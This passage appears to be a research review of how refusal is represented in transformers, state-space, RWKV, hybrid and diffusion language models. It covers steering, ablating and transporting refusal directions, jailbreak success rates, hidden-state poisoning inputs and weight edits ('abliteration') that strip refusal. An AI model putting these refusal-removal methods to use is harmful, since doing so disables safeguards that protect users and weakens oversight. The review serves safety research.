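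The residual-stream result is hard to believe. A random vector four times as long as the activation should overwhelm the rest of the stream, yet the ASR didn't change. The result also conflicts with the channel-mix result. The channel mix is the last thing a layer adds to the stream, so adding a vector to its output should be the same as adding that vector at the end of the layer, just as in Mamba. But a random vector of length 13.5 cut the ASR by two thirds when added to the channel-mix output, while one 150 times as long had no effect when added to the residual stream. The experiments may have differed in some detail of how the researchers applied the vectors. Until someone explains the discrepancy, the result isn't good evidence that RWKV's residual stream is insensitive to a refusal direction.

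The control that holds the added length constant could have helped, but the paper reports its results only for Falcon-Mamba and Mistral. When the researchers steered the time-mix output at a fixed strength chosen to keep the text coherent, the attack success rate fell from 47.5% (19 of 40) to 27.5% (11 of 40), but the confidence intervals overlap.

### Why residual-stream directions work in other studies

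Directions estimated in the residual stream can control refusal in some models. Arditi and colleagues used them to control it in all 13 transformers they tried. Marbut and colleagues did the same in three mixture-of-experts models, and Kompella and Mahajan in a fourth.

Bosco and Srinivasan's own finer measurements also contradict it. They tried smaller vectors, with lengths set as a fraction of the residual stream's typical activation length. In Llama 3.1 8B, where the jailbreak succeeded 27.5% of the time, adding a residual-stream direction at 5% of that length lowered the success rate to 7.5% and left the text fully coherent. Adding the attention-output direction at the same place and strength lowered it only to 20%. With 40 prompts, those rates are 3 and 8 successful attacks, too few to show which direction is better, but the residual-stream direction certainly did not fail.

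Steering along the residual-stream direction produced incoherent text at lower strengths than steering along the attention-output or layer-output direction. In Llama, steering at 10% of the residual stream's typical length made more than a quarter of outputs incoherent with the residual-stream direction, but none with the attention-output direction. In Falcon-Mamba, text became incoherent at 20% with the residual-stream direction and was still coherent at 25% with the layer-output direction. The main comparison used vectors of length 4, about 29% of the stream's typical 13.8, which was too strong for the residual-stream direction but suited the other. Lowering the strength also helped conditional activation steering, reducing its ASR on Falcon-Mamba from 100% to 41%, still well above the write-site result.

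Steering at eight layers may be part of the reason. The residual stream changes only gradually from layer to layer, so directions estimated there are probably similar, and their effects add up. Eight vectors of length 4 sum to a vector of length 32 if they all point the same way, but only $4\sqrt{8}$, or about 11.3, if they are all perpendicular. Directions from separate layer outputs could be closer to perpendicular, since each layer contributes something different. When Arditi and colleagues added a vector, they avoided this problem by doing so at a single layer. The conflicting results on steering mixture-of-experts models followed a similar pattern, in which steering at one well-chosen layer worked and steering at twenty did not.

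The two groups also averaged over different tokens. Arditi and colleagues used tokens after the instruction, which are the same in every prompt, while Bosco and Srinivasan's definitions average over the tokens of the prompt, including the request. The residual stream starts as the token embeddings, the stored vectors from which Thapliyal could already distinguish harmful prompts from harmless ones. When the harmless average is subtracted from the harmful one, these embeddings cancel out at a fixed token after the instruction, but not in an average over the request. A residual-stream direction averaged over the request may therefore contain a lot of information about vocabulary, which a direction computed from one layer's output leaves out.

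Arditi and colleagues tested every candidate direction and kept the one that controlled refusal best. Bosco and Srinivasan used fixed bands of layers in most of their models, but in the two state-space models, including Falcon-Mamba, they chose layers by how well a probe could detect harm there. Probe accuracy is a poor guide to which layers control refusal. Running the Arditi procedure on Falcon-Mamba, once in the residual stream and once on the layer outputs, would show whether the state-space design makes any difference.

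Layer outputs may still be a more practical place to steer Mamba than the residual stream. In Falcon3-Mamba-7B, a separately trained model, steering with layer-output directions lowered the attack success rate from 56% to 4.5% for a jailbreak that presents the request as fiction. The same procedure in the residual stream lowered it only to 45%, at both strengths tested. This supports the limited claim that, in two state-space models and with this estimation method, layer outputs give a direction that is easier to use.

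### Steering only when a detector fires

Adding a refusal direction to every prompt makes a model refuse far too often, so Bosco and Srinivasan use a probe to decide when to add it. The probe reads the prompt once. If it classifies the request as harmful, they add the direction throughout the reply. Otherwise the model runs unchanged. The table gives the attack success rate (ASR) on Falcon-Mamba for 200 harmful prompts.

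| Jailbreak | Without the gate | With the gate |
|---|---|---|
| Prefix injection | 98.0% | 5.0% |
| Fictional framing | 87.0% | 16.5% |
| Role-play as a persona | 81.5% | 30.0% |

With the gate, refusals of harmless but alarming-sounding requests stayed at 12%, compared with 86% when the same vector was always on. However, the detector had been trained to ignore exactly this kind of prompt. On a harder set, it wrongly flagged 21% of harmless prompts, and the gated model refused 46.3% of the whole set, up from 32.5%.

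The researchers concede that the steering adds nothing to the defence. They compared the gate with a system that uses the same detector but returns a fixed refusal whenever it fires. Both systems blocked all the attacks in that test, and the fixed-refusal system refused 47.5% of the harder harmless prompts, almost the same share as the gate. The gate is better understood as an experiment showing that the direction can restore refusal under a jailbreak.

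The 5.0% attack success rate (ASR) holds only for short replies of at most 64 tokens, roughly a paragraph. With a 256-token limit, the ASR rose to 17.5% and only 10.5% of the replies were coherent. Halving the steering strength restored coherence, but the ASR went back up to 98%. None of the strengths tested both blocked the attack and kept longer replies readable.

Under the role-play jailbreak, the steering vector could start a refusal more easily than it could sustain one. Of 200 steered replies, 169 opened with a disclaimer, compared with 13 without steering, but some then gave the harmful answer. Also suppressing a second direction, which represented the persona, lowered the attack success rate to 17.5%. In RWKV-6, the same combination made the model less safe than it was without steering.

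A fixed refusal avoids both problems because the model never writes the reply, but it still depends on the detector, as the gate does. Falcon-Mamba's detector fired on all 100 prompts even when the researchers optimised text specifically to defeat the gate, and the ASR was 1%, compared with 15% for the same prompts without the gate. RWKV-6's detector flagged every harmful prompt in its plain form but none once the researchers had wrapped them in a well-known role-play prompt.

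## Do different architectures represent refusal in the same way?

Researchers have found refusal directions in dense transformers, mixture-of-experts models and Falcon-Mamba, but these need not be the same direction. Bosco and Srinivasan argue that they are the same apart from a change of coordinates, because a single rotation can turn a transformer's refusal direction into one that controls refusal in a state-space model. The conversion does work, but they fitted the rotation on harmful and harmless prompts, so its success may show only that both models distinguish the two kinds of prompt.

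### Copying a direction unchanged

The simplest test is to copy a direction from one model into another. In *Activation Steering for Masked Diffusion Language Models*, Shnaidman, Feiglin and colleagues (2025) tried this with a masked diffusion model, which starts with a reply made entirely of blanks and fills them in over several steps, in any order rather than from left to right. It is still a transformer, but each token can attend to the tokens after it as well as those before it.

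One direction was enough to steer refusal in these models. In LLaDA-8B-Instruct, removing a difference-in-means direction at every layer, token and step lowered the refusal rate on 100 harmful prompts from 97% to zero. The share of replies that a safety classifier labeled safe fell from 99% to 16%. LLaDA-1.5 gave similar results, but a third model, MMaDA, refused only 26% of the prompts before the intervention. The paper reports no control with a random direction, and some of the replies labeled unsafe were useless. In one example, the steered model answered a request about stealing hospital records with advice on where to place a fire alarm.

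Because LLaDA's attention is two-way, the researchers could compute a refusal direction from the formatting tokens that come before the request, and removing it lowered LLaDA's refusals to 4%. This would be impossible in an autoregressive model, where tokens attend only to themselves and earlier tokens. Its activations before the request are the same for every request, so the difference in means is zero.

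In LLaDA, a refusal direction computed from English prompts also worked on Chinese prompts, and vice versa, reducing refusals to 3% or less. But when Shnaidman and colleagues applied LLaDA's direction to Llama-3-8B-Instruct, an autoregressive model, it had no measurable effect. They conclude that how a model represents safety depends on its architecture.

That conclusion doesn't follow, because they applied the vector without fitting a map between the two models. Training starts from random weights, so the 500th number in one model's residual stream need not represent the same thing as the 500th number in another's. Copying would probably fail even between two separately trained transformers of identical design. When Bosco and Srinivasan compared directions from different models without a map, the cosine similarity was 0.01. Two random directions in 4,096 dimensions typically have a cosine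 of about $1/\sqrt{4096}$, or 0.016, so a copied direction is no better aligned than a random one. The English direction worked on Chinese prompts because the same model, with the same coordinates, processes both languages.

### Finding the best rotation

To fit a map, an experimenter runs the same prompts through both models and looks for a rule that turns each source activation into the matching target activation. Let the columns of $X_s$ and $X_t$ hold the source and target activations, one prompt per column. The orthogonal Procrustes problem is to find the rotation $R$ that brings them closest together:

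$$R = \underset{R^\top R = I}{\arg\min}\ \lVert R X_s - X_t \rVert_F^2, \qquad R = UV^\top \ \text{ where } \ U\Sigma V^\top = X_t X_s^\top.$$

The singular value decomposition on the right produces pairs of directions, one in each model, along which the activations vary together, ordered from strongest to weakest. The rotation maps each source direction to its partner.

Suppose each model's activations have two numbers, with the average already subtracted. A harmful prompt gives (4, 3) in the source model and (0, 5) in the target, and a harmless prompt gives (−4, −3) and (0, −5). A turn of about 53 degrees matches them:

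$$R = \begin{pmatrix} 0.6 & -0.8 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}, \qquad R\begin{pmatrix}4\\3\end{pmatrix} = \begin{pmatrix}0\\5\end{pmatrix}.$$

(The condition $R^\top R = I$ also allows reflections, which this example leaves out.)

A rotation preserves lengths and angles. Suppose the source model represents politeness along (0, 1), which has a cosine of 0.6 with the model's harm direction. The rotation sends (0, 1) to (−0.8, 0.6), which has the same cosine with the target's harm direction.

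A free linear map has no such restriction. The smallest one that fits the same two prompts is

$$W = \begin{pmatrix} 0 & 0 \\ 0.8 & 0.6 \end{pmatrix}.$$

It also maps (4, 3) to (0, 5), but maps politeness to (0, 0.6), which lies along the target's harm direction. Almost any source direction would end up there, so a successful transfer through $W$ would be weak evidence about the source model.

The same thing can happen at full size. Bosco and Srinivasan used ridge regression, which fits a free map while penalising large entries by an amount $\lambda$. Some algebra shows that whatever direction $r$ goes in, the result is a weighted sum of the target's own activations $x_i^{t}$ on the paired prompts:

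$$Wr = \sum_i a_i\, x_i^{t}, \qquad a = (X_s^\top X_s + \lambda I)^{-1} X_s^\top r.$$

If the weights $a_i$ are positive for harmful prompts and negative for harmless ones, the sum is close to the target's difference in means. The map then reconstructs the target's refusal direction from the target's data, using the source only to sort the prompts. The free map turned even random source directions into directions with a cosine of up to 0.515 to the target's refusal direction.

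### Transporting a probe

In the first test of the rotation, the researchers trained a probe to detect harm in Llama-3.1-8B, rotated it into Falcon-Mamba's coordinates, and used it on Falcon-Mamba's activations. It reached an AUROC of 1.00, the same as a probe trained on Falcon-Mamba, even on prompts matched for wording. A Llama probe rotated into RWKV-6's coordinates also reached 1.00.

As a control, they fitted the rotation on mismatched pairs, in which the source and target activations came from different prompts. The AUROC fell to 0.33 in Falcon-Mamba and 0.43 in RWKV-6, both below 0.5, which can easily happen with an arbitrary direction.

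Perfect scores can't show differences, so the researchers also held out each of eight categories of harm in turn and tested on it. On discrimination, the hardest category, the target's own probe scored 0.78 and the transported probe scored 0.75. Across all eight categories, the two probes' scores had a correlation of 0.99, whether the source was Llama or Mistral. Without the discrimination category, the correlation for Llama fell to 0.85.

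Both explanations predict this close tracking. Bosco and Srinivasan take it as evidence against a map that had merely found the target's own harm direction, since such a map "would not know which categories are hard for the target". But if the map turns the source probe into a near copy of the target's probe, the copy will fail on the same prompts as the original.

### Removing the transported direction

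The second test was causal. The researchers rotated Llama's refusal direction into Falcon-Mamba and removed it there while the model answered plain harmful prompts. The attack success rate (ASR) rose from 10.5% to 44.0%, compared with 41.5% when they removed Falcon-Mamba's own direction and 9.0% when they removed a random one. Using Mistral's direction instead of Llama's gave 45.0%.

The rotated direction and Falcon-Mamba's own had a cosine of 0.998, so the two experiments removed practically the same vector. The agreement between 44.0% and 41.5% is therefore less informative than it looks. We still need to explain how the rotation produced a vector so close to Falcon-Mamba's own.

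It did so only after the researchers standardised the activations, dividing each dimension by its spread. With raw activations, the cosine was 0.68 from Llama and 0.35 from Mistral, and removing the converted direction barely changed the ASR. Standardising is reasonable because a few dimensions with large values would otherwise dominate the fit. But the conversion then rescales, rotates and rescales again, so it no longer preserves angles exactly.

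The effect in RWKV-6 was less specific. Removing Llama's rotated direction from the time-mix output raised the ASR from 3.0% to 54.7%, but removing a random direction raised it to 32.3%. RWKV-6 seems sensitive to almost any change at that point, since adding a random vector there had also made it less safe. The judge may have exaggerated the random effect, though. Among the replies on which two human raters agreed, 17 of 28 gave harmful help with the rotated direction removed, compared with 1 of 17 with the random one removed. The samples are small, but they suggest that the true gap is wider than 22 points.

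The researchers also tested three pairs of models both ways, this time with the free map. After mapping each random control direction, they made it perpendicular to the target's refusal direction so that the map couldn't leak the refusal direction into the control.

| Transfer | ASR before | Own direction removed | Transported direction removed | Random direction removed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.0% |
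| Falcon-Mamba → Llama 3.1 | 2.5% | 50.5% | 79.0% | 8.0% |
| Mistral → Falcon-Mamba | 10.5% | 41.5% | 36.5% | 9.5% |
| Falcon-Mamba → Mistral | 26.5% | 50.0% | 60.0% | 27.0% |
| Llama 3.1 → Falcon3-Mamba | 0.0% | 42.0% | 25.5% | 0.0% |
| Falcon3-Mamba → Llama 3.1 | 2.5% | 51.5% | 55.5% | 2.5% |

The transported direction beat the random one by at least 25 points in every row. Its effect didn't always match that of the target's own direction, and from Falcon-Mamba to Llama it removed far more refusals than Llama's own direction did. At least 77% of the replies in these tests were coherent, so incoherent replies can't account for most of that difference. The transported direction may include other directions that support refusal, which removing the target's difference in means leaves in place.

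These six results show that the transfer works both ways, but they come from the map that can itself build the target's direction. The stricter rotation has been shown to work only from transformers into other architectures (Falcon-Mamba, RWKV-6 and the hybrid Zamba2). When the researchers rotated Falcon-Mamba's direction into Mistral, the ASR reached 92.5%, but only 3% of the replies were coherent, so they rightly don't count it as a successful transfer.

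Adding a transported direction was less effective than removing one. Llama's direction, transported through the free map, lowered the prefix-injection jailbreak's success rate on Falcon-Mamba from 97.0% to 28.5%, while Falcon-Mamba's own direction lowered it to 5.0%. Directions mapped into the transformers' residual streams helped little.

### What the rotation learns from harmful prompts

For any two directions, there is a rotation that sends one to the other, despite Bosco and Srinivasan's claim that a rotation "cannot synthesize a direction". A rotation is more constrained than a free map, but the constraint matters only when one rotation has to line up many directions at once. A rotation in 4,096 dimensions has about 8.4 million adjustable parameters, and Bosco and Srinivasan fitted theirs on 150 to 250 pairs of prompts, which leaves most of it undetermined.

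Those prompts included both harmful and harmless ones. If this contrast is the strongest pattern the models share, it will be the first pair in the decomposition, and the rotation will map the source's harm direction to the target's. Two models could therefore pass this test even if they had nothing else in common.

The mismatched pairs don't rule this out. If the researchers had paired each harmful prompt with a different harmful prompt, and each harmless one with a different harmless one, the group averages would still have lined up and the transported probe should still have worked. Since its score collapsed, the shuffling probably mixed harmful prompts with harmless ones. If so, the control shows that the fit has to keep the two groups apart. Shuffling within each group would test whether it needs anything more.

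A stricter design fits the maps between models without refusal data. In *Learning Cross-Model Activation Alignments with Explicit Many-to-Many Layer Maps* (2026), the experimenters freeze maps fitted this way, then use them to transfer a refusal-suppressing intervention, re-tuning at most its strength. If a direction still works after such a map transfers it between a transformer and a state-space model, harmful prompts in the fitting data can't explain why.

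The role-play jailbreak adds a "persona" component to a model's activations, and the angle between this component and the refusal direction differed between the architectures tested. Bosco and Srinivasan measured a cosine of +0.65 in Llama's residual stream and +0.74 in Mistral's, but −0.30 in both Falcon Mamba models and −0.49 in RWKV-6. Rotations preserve cosines, so no rotation could map both of Llama's directions onto both of RWKV-6's. Rescaling can change angles, though, and the cosine also depends on where it is measured, since it was close to zero at the transformers' attention outputs. Even so, the refusal direction seems to match across architectures much more closely than the persona direction, which affects whether refusal succeeds.

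### Using a transported direction when labels are scarce

A transported direction could be useful even if the models share only the distinction between harmful and harmless prompts. The researchers compared two ways a developer could use between 4 and 64 labelled prompts for Falcon-Mamba. The developer could compute a difference in means directly from the prompts, or use them to fit a free map and carry over a direction computed in Llama from many more labelled prompts. The researchers tested both methods on a category of harm that was absent from the data used for either.

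With 64 prompts, the transported direction had an AUROC of 0.92 and the direct one 0.87. At a false alarm rate of 5% on harmless prompts, the transported direction flagged 74.2% of harmful prompts and the direct one 62.8%. At a 1% false alarm rate, they flagged 65.7% and 57.9%. The transported direction did no better on familiar categories, where four labels were already enough for a perfect score.

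The formula for the free map shows that transport, like the direct method, produces a weighted sum of Falcon-Mamba's activations on the same few prompts. The direct method weights every harmful prompt equally. Transport may help because it takes its weights from Llama, and these vary between prompts and reflect what Llama learned from its larger set.

Transporting a refusal direction from Llama to Falcon-Mamba has a narrower practical use than one might expect from the numbers. The labels apply to the prompts whichever model is used, so a developer who has Llama's labelled prompts can run them all through Falcon-Mamba and compute a direction there. Transport is useful when someone has published a direction but withheld the prompts. The result also comes from only one pair of models.

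### Shared harm, shared refusal or shared data

The results best support the claim that these models share a distinction between harmful and harmless requests. Each model represents it along a direction that a map can find from a few hundred prompts.

The transfer results are weaker evidence that the models share a trigger for refusal. Removing the direction transported from Llama makes Falcon-Mamba give harmful answers, but the map almost exactly reproduces Falcon-Mamba's own difference-in-means vector, which was already known to control its refusals. The transfer may therefore work even if the source model never refuses. A direct test would take the harm direction from a model that detects harm but rarely refuses, such as Codestral-Mamba, rotate it into Falcon-Mamba, and remove it there. If this works as well as removing Llama's direction, the source supplies only the distinction between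 harmful and harmless prompts, and the link to refusal is in Falcon-Mamba.

Similar training data could explain either kind of match. Developers train most chat models on overlapping web text and similar examples of what to refuse, so models with different mixers may learn similar distinctions. To separate the effects of data and architecture, researchers would have to train a transformer and a state-space model on the same text but different refusal examples, then compare them with a second such pair trained on the same refusal examples.

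Nearly all of the cross-architecture evidence comes from one preprint on models of 7 to 8 billion parameters, and RWKV-6 has only one safety-trained release to test. It is still unclear whether masked diffusion models like LLaDA represent refusal the same way autoregressive models do. Fitting a rotation between LLaDA and Llama-3-8B-Instruct would show whether the copy failed because the two models represent refusal differently or only because their coordinates differ.

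## How do hybrid models divide refusal between attention and recurrence?

Bosco and Srinivasan suppressed a refusal direction in the hybrid model Zamba2-7B, separately in its recurrent (Mamba) layers and its attention layers. Suppressing it in the Mamba layers removed almost all refusals, while suppressing it in the attention layers had little effect. Refusal in this model therefore seems to depend mostly on the recurrent layers, although the two tests also differed in strength and depth.

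### How hybrids combine the layers

Zamba2-7B has 81 layers, and only 13 of them include attention. These 13 layers alternate between two shared attention blocks, whereas each Mamba mixer has its own weights. To steer attention at one depth, an experimenter has to track which layer is using the shared block.

Jamba, a family of larger hybrids, also consists mostly of Mamba blocks, which make up seven eighths of the total according to *Hidden State Poisoning Attacks against Mamba-based Language Models* (Le Mercier, Develder and Demeester, 2026).

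Recent Qwen models combine ordinary attention with linear attention, which counts as recurrent because it keeps a fixed-size state. In *Component Ablation for Efficient Hybrid Language Model Architectures*, Borobia, Seguí-Mas and Tormo-Carbó (2026) studied Qwen3.5-0.8B, which has 18 linear-attention layers and 6 ordinary attention layers. They also studied Falcon-H1, which runs attention and Mamba in parallel in every block and adds their outputs.

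Attention layers are a minority in Zamba2, Jamba and Qwen3.5. They could still matter a great deal for refusal, because only attention can access an earlier instruction directly.

### Suppressing refusal at each site in Zamba2

Bosco and Srinivasan rotated Llama 3.1's refusal direction into Zamba2's coordinates and suppressed it at the write site of either the attention layers or the Mamba layers. The strength of this suppression was adjustable, unlike that of the removal formula used in dense models. The table gives the ASR on 180 plain harmful prompts, 60 from each of three runs.

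| Site | No intervention | Transported direction suppressed | Random direction suppressed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Attention output | 8.9% | 16.7% | 8.9% |
| Mamba output | 8.9% | 93.3% | 22.8% |

The gap at the Mamba output is about 70 points, compared with 22 in the same kind of test on RWKV-6. At the attention output, the model answered 30 prompts with the transported direction suppressed and 16 with the random one suppressed. The researchers consider this indecisive because the confidence intervals overlap. Requiring intervals that don't overlap is strict, since a simple test on those counts gives a p-value of about 0.03 if all 180 prompts are independent. Human raters found harmful help in two of the 14 replies they read from the transported-direction condition and one of the 15 from the random condition. Attention probably has a small effect at this suppression strength.

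### Checking that the answers made sense

The first test at the Mamba output was misleading. The researchers used a strength of 16, which had worked for adding a refusal direction there, and the ASR rose to 100%. But it also rose to 85% with the random direction. Much of the text was incoherent under both, and the judge was again counting incoherent text as compliance.

They then repeated the test at several strengths and screened each reply for repetition. A reply passed if at least half of its adjacent word pairs were distinct and no word made up more than 30% of the text. For example, "the key is here" written three times in a row fails because only four of its 11 adjacent pairs are distinct, even though each word makes up 25% of the text.

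| Strength | ASR, transported | Coherent, transported | ASR, random | Coherent, random |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 4 | 20.0% | 100% | 13.3% | 100% |
| 8 | 60.0% | 100% | 5.0% | 100% |
| 12 | 91.7% | 88.3% | 25.0% | 100% |
| 16 | 100% | 68.3% | 85.0% | 41.7% |
| 24 | 100% | 26.7% | 98.3% | 66.7% |

(A safety classifier judged the replies at strengths 8 and 12. The other ASRs come from a cruder check of the wording.)

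The researchers chose a strength of 12, the highest at which at least 80% of replies were coherent with the transported direction suppressed. The cutoff is arbitrary, but the conclusion doesn't depend on it, because the gap was already 55 points at strength 8, where every reply passed the coherence screen. Incoherent text can't explain the result at strength 12 either. The judge counted 55 of the 60 replies as harmful and 7 failed the screen, so at least 48 were both harmful and coherent. However, the screen detects only repetition, so a fluent but useless answer would pass it.

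### Why attention first looked like the right place

Bosco and Srinivasan first tested suppression only at the attention output. Because the effect was small, they concluded that the transported direction only weakly influenced refusal in the hybrid model. They later attributed this conclusion to an incomplete search.

Adding Zamba2's own refusal direction at attention lowered the success rate of the prefix-injection jailbreak from 31.7% to zero. At the Mamba output, the effect depended on the layers chosen. An early group lowered the success rate from 27.5% to 5.0%, while a middle group raised it to 40.0%.

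But the zero at the attention output is partly because the model refused nearly everything. With the direction always on there, Zamba2 refused 99% of harmless but alarming-sounding prompts, compared with 63% with steering at the Mamba output and 11% without steering.

Adding a refusal direction at one site shows whether later layers respond to it, while suppressing it there shows whether the model relied on that site's contribution. Suppose that on a harmful prompt, attention contributes 1 unit of refusal signal and Mamba contributes 9, and the model refuses above 5. Removing attention's share leaves 9, so the model still refuses, but removing Mamba's share leaves 1, so it answers. On a harmless prompt with no refusal signal, adding 6 units at either site causes a refusal. Attention can therefore be a good place to add refusal even if it normally contributes little.

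Its advantage for adding refusal may also be specific to this model. In the smaller Zamba2-2.7B, the researchers found no steering strength at the attention output that both lowered the ASR and kept the text coherent. Steering the Mamba output lowered the ASR only from 98.3% to 81.7%.

Using a detector to decide when to steer kept refusals of ordinary harmless prompts at 3%. But the detector responded to the jailbreak's wording as well as to harm, and it fired on every harmless prompt wrapped in a jailbreak template. Training it on wrapped harmless prompts fixed this at the attention output but not at the Mamba output. So in Zamba2, the attention output is the better place to detect harm in a jailbreak prompt, even though suppressing refusal works far better at the Mamba output.

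Zamba2 also complicates the claim that refusal directions from the residual stream don't work, because one did work there, though only in a very narrow range of strengths. Adding it at a fifth of the stream's typical activation length lowered the jailbreak's success rate from 36.7% to 1.7%, and every reply was coherent. At three tenths, the success rate rose to 88.3%, and nearly all the replies were still coherent.

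### Was the comparison fair?

The researchers tried seven suppression strengths at the Mamba output but report only one, 8, at the attention output. The text stayed fully coherent at that strength, so they could have tried a higher one, which might have removed more refusals.

The depth of an intervention may also matter, because later layers can build on an early change. In the settings listed for Zamba2, the Mamba intervention covers four layers between 20 and 32, and the attention intervention covers five layers between 36 and 60.

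Bosco and Srinivasan suggest that Mamba matters more than attention simply because Zamba2 has more Mamba layers. They measured the difference between harmful and harmless prompts as a fraction of each site's typical activation. The difference averaged 0.28 for attention and 0.37 for Mamba. Multiplying these averages by the number of layers gives about 3.6 for attention and 24.9 for Mamba.

That can't fully explain the result, because the intervention changed only four Mamba layers. At the average of 0.37 per layer, four layers account for about 1.5, less than the attention total. Either those four layers have an effect out of proportion to their share of the signal, or later layers amplify the change. A fairer test would suppress the direction in equal numbers of attention and Mamba layers at similar depths, and try a full range of strengths for both layer types.

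### Refusal or general damage?

Hybrids need both attention and recurrent layers for almost everything, so disabling every layer of one kind would be a poor way to find out how they divide refusal. Borobia and colleagues disabled each component in two small hybrids and measured perplexity and accuracy on MMLU, where guessing gives 25%.

| Model | Component disabled | MMLU | Perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|
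| Qwen3.5-0.8B | None | 48.9% | 7.6 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Linear attention | 25.0% | 268,337 |
| Qwen3.5-0.8B | Ordinary attention | 21.4% | 625 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | None | 56.8% | 5.6 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Mamba | 22.4% | 295 |
| Falcon-H1-0.5B | Attention | 22.8% | 17.7 |

Losing either component reduced both Qwen and Falcon-H1 to guessing on MMLU, but losing the recurrent one harmed text prediction far more. The Qwen comparison is uneven because 18 layers are removed in one case and 6 in the other, along with their feed-forward networks. Falcon-H1 gives a cleaner comparison because every block has both components, so disabling one leaves the rest of the block working.

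The effect of disabling layers also depended on their depth. Disabling Mamba in the first third of Falcon-H1 lowered its MMLU score to 25.5%, while disabling it in the last third lowered the score only to 53.8%. In Qwen, removing six random layers gave an average perplexity of 41,154, but almost all of that came from one of the five trials, which removed the first layer. The other four averaged 350, less than the 625 from removing the six attention layers. A control that removes random layers from a hybrid therefore has to match the depth of the layers it is compared with, as well as their number.

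The study used base models and didn't measure refusal, but it shows how easily an experimenter could mistake general damage for a loss of refusal. If disabling all of Zamba2's Mamba layers stopped its refusals, the model would probably have lost most of its other abilities too.

Bosco and Srinivasan's test is much narrower, because it suppresses one direction in a few layers. Suppressing the transported direction raised the attack success rate by 84 points, while suppressing a random direction in the same layers raised it by only 14, so general damage probably explains only a small part of the effect. Measuring the model's MMLU score under suppression would test this better than checking for repeated words.

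### Can an input erase a safety instruction?

Recurrent layers have another weakness that could affect refusal. Some inputs make Mamba overwrite its state and lose what it has read. In the earlier one-number example, three large steps in a row would leave only 0.2% of the old state.

Le Mercier and colleagues tested whether models could answer true-or-false questions about research abstracts after reading disruptive inputs. On their scale, 0 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Mamba 2.8B scored 0.242 normally and an average of 0.091 after seven disruptive inputs written in ordinary language. Its accuracy fell from about 62% to 55%, though it was already weak at the task. Pythia, a transformer trained on the same data, scored too close to zero to reveal any loss. A stronger transformer, SmolLM3, remained almost perfect.

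Jamba-1.7-Mini also scored at least 0.992 after each ordinary-language input when the prompt contained no warnings or reminders. But its attention layers protect it only partly. Its performance collapsed under some inputs optimised using access to a model's internals, and disruptive inputs made it more likely to follow malicious instructions planted in a text.

Le Mercier and colleagues warn that a model could forget safety constraints in the same way, but these tests measured whether models lost information, not whether they stopped refusing. Safety training changes the weights, which no input can overwrite, so a model that has forgotten its system prompt could still refuse a harmful request that it reads afterwards. If the input erased the request itself, the model might fail to refuse, but it also couldn't give a useful answer.

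A test of whether safety instructions are at risk would need requests that the model refuses only when the system prompt tells it to. The experimenter would put the disruptive input between the instruction and the request, and use harmless text of the same length as a control. If refusals fell only with the disruptive input, and the model could still answer questions about the request but not about the instruction, it would probably have lost the instruction. In a hybrid, blocking attention to the system prompt would show how far attention protects the instruction.

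### Refusal removal in hybrid Qwen models

In *Is Abliteration Getting Harder?*, Young (2026) edited the weights of five pairs of older and newer models to remove refusal, then compared how much remained. In two of the pairs, the older model was a Qwen2.5 transformer and the newer one was a hybrid with linear attention. The table shows the share of 972 harmful prompts that each model still refused.

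| Edit | Qwen2.5-32B | Qwen3.8-27B (hybrid) | Qwen2.5-7B | Qwen3.5-4B (hybrid) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 76.8% | 89.9% | 72.1% | 88.5% |
| Difference in means | 47.4% | 74.3% | 20.6% | 54.6% |
| Adjusted difference in means | 3.9% | 14.0% | 13.8% | 18.0% |
| Several directions | 42.7% | 38.0% | 12.2% | 21.9% |
| Edit fitted to the model's outputs | 6.1% | 40.4% | 4.7% | 18.9% |

The hybrids refused more often than their counterparts after most of the edits, but they had also refused more often before them. Averaged over the methods that remove refusal directions, the hybrid's refusal rate was 10.7 points higher in the larger pair and 17.3 points higher in the smaller pair. Before editing, the gaps were 13.1 and 16.4 points, so the higher starting rates could account for nearly all of the difference after editing.

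The results also depended heavily on the random seed. When Young repeated the edits on the smaller pair with a different seed, the refusal rates changed by a median of 9.4 points and by as much as 25.2. The 14.2-point gap for the edit fitted to the model's outputs disappeared.

A newer model can be harder to edit even without linear attention. The largest increase for direction-based edits, 36.9 points, was in a pair of OLMo models that have no recurrent layers. The Qwen pairs also differ in size, training and the ability to process images, so the comparison can't isolate the effect of linear attention. Refusal can still be removed from a model that uses linear attention. A publicly released edited version of Qwen3.8-27B refused only 1.4% of the prompts, and its average benchmark score stayed within a point of the original's.

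Neither Qwen3.8-27B nor Zamba2 has experts, so these results don't cover refusal in hybrid MoE models, such as Qwen3-Next and some versions of Granite 4.0. In those models, suppressing a direction in the recurrent layers could also change the routing.
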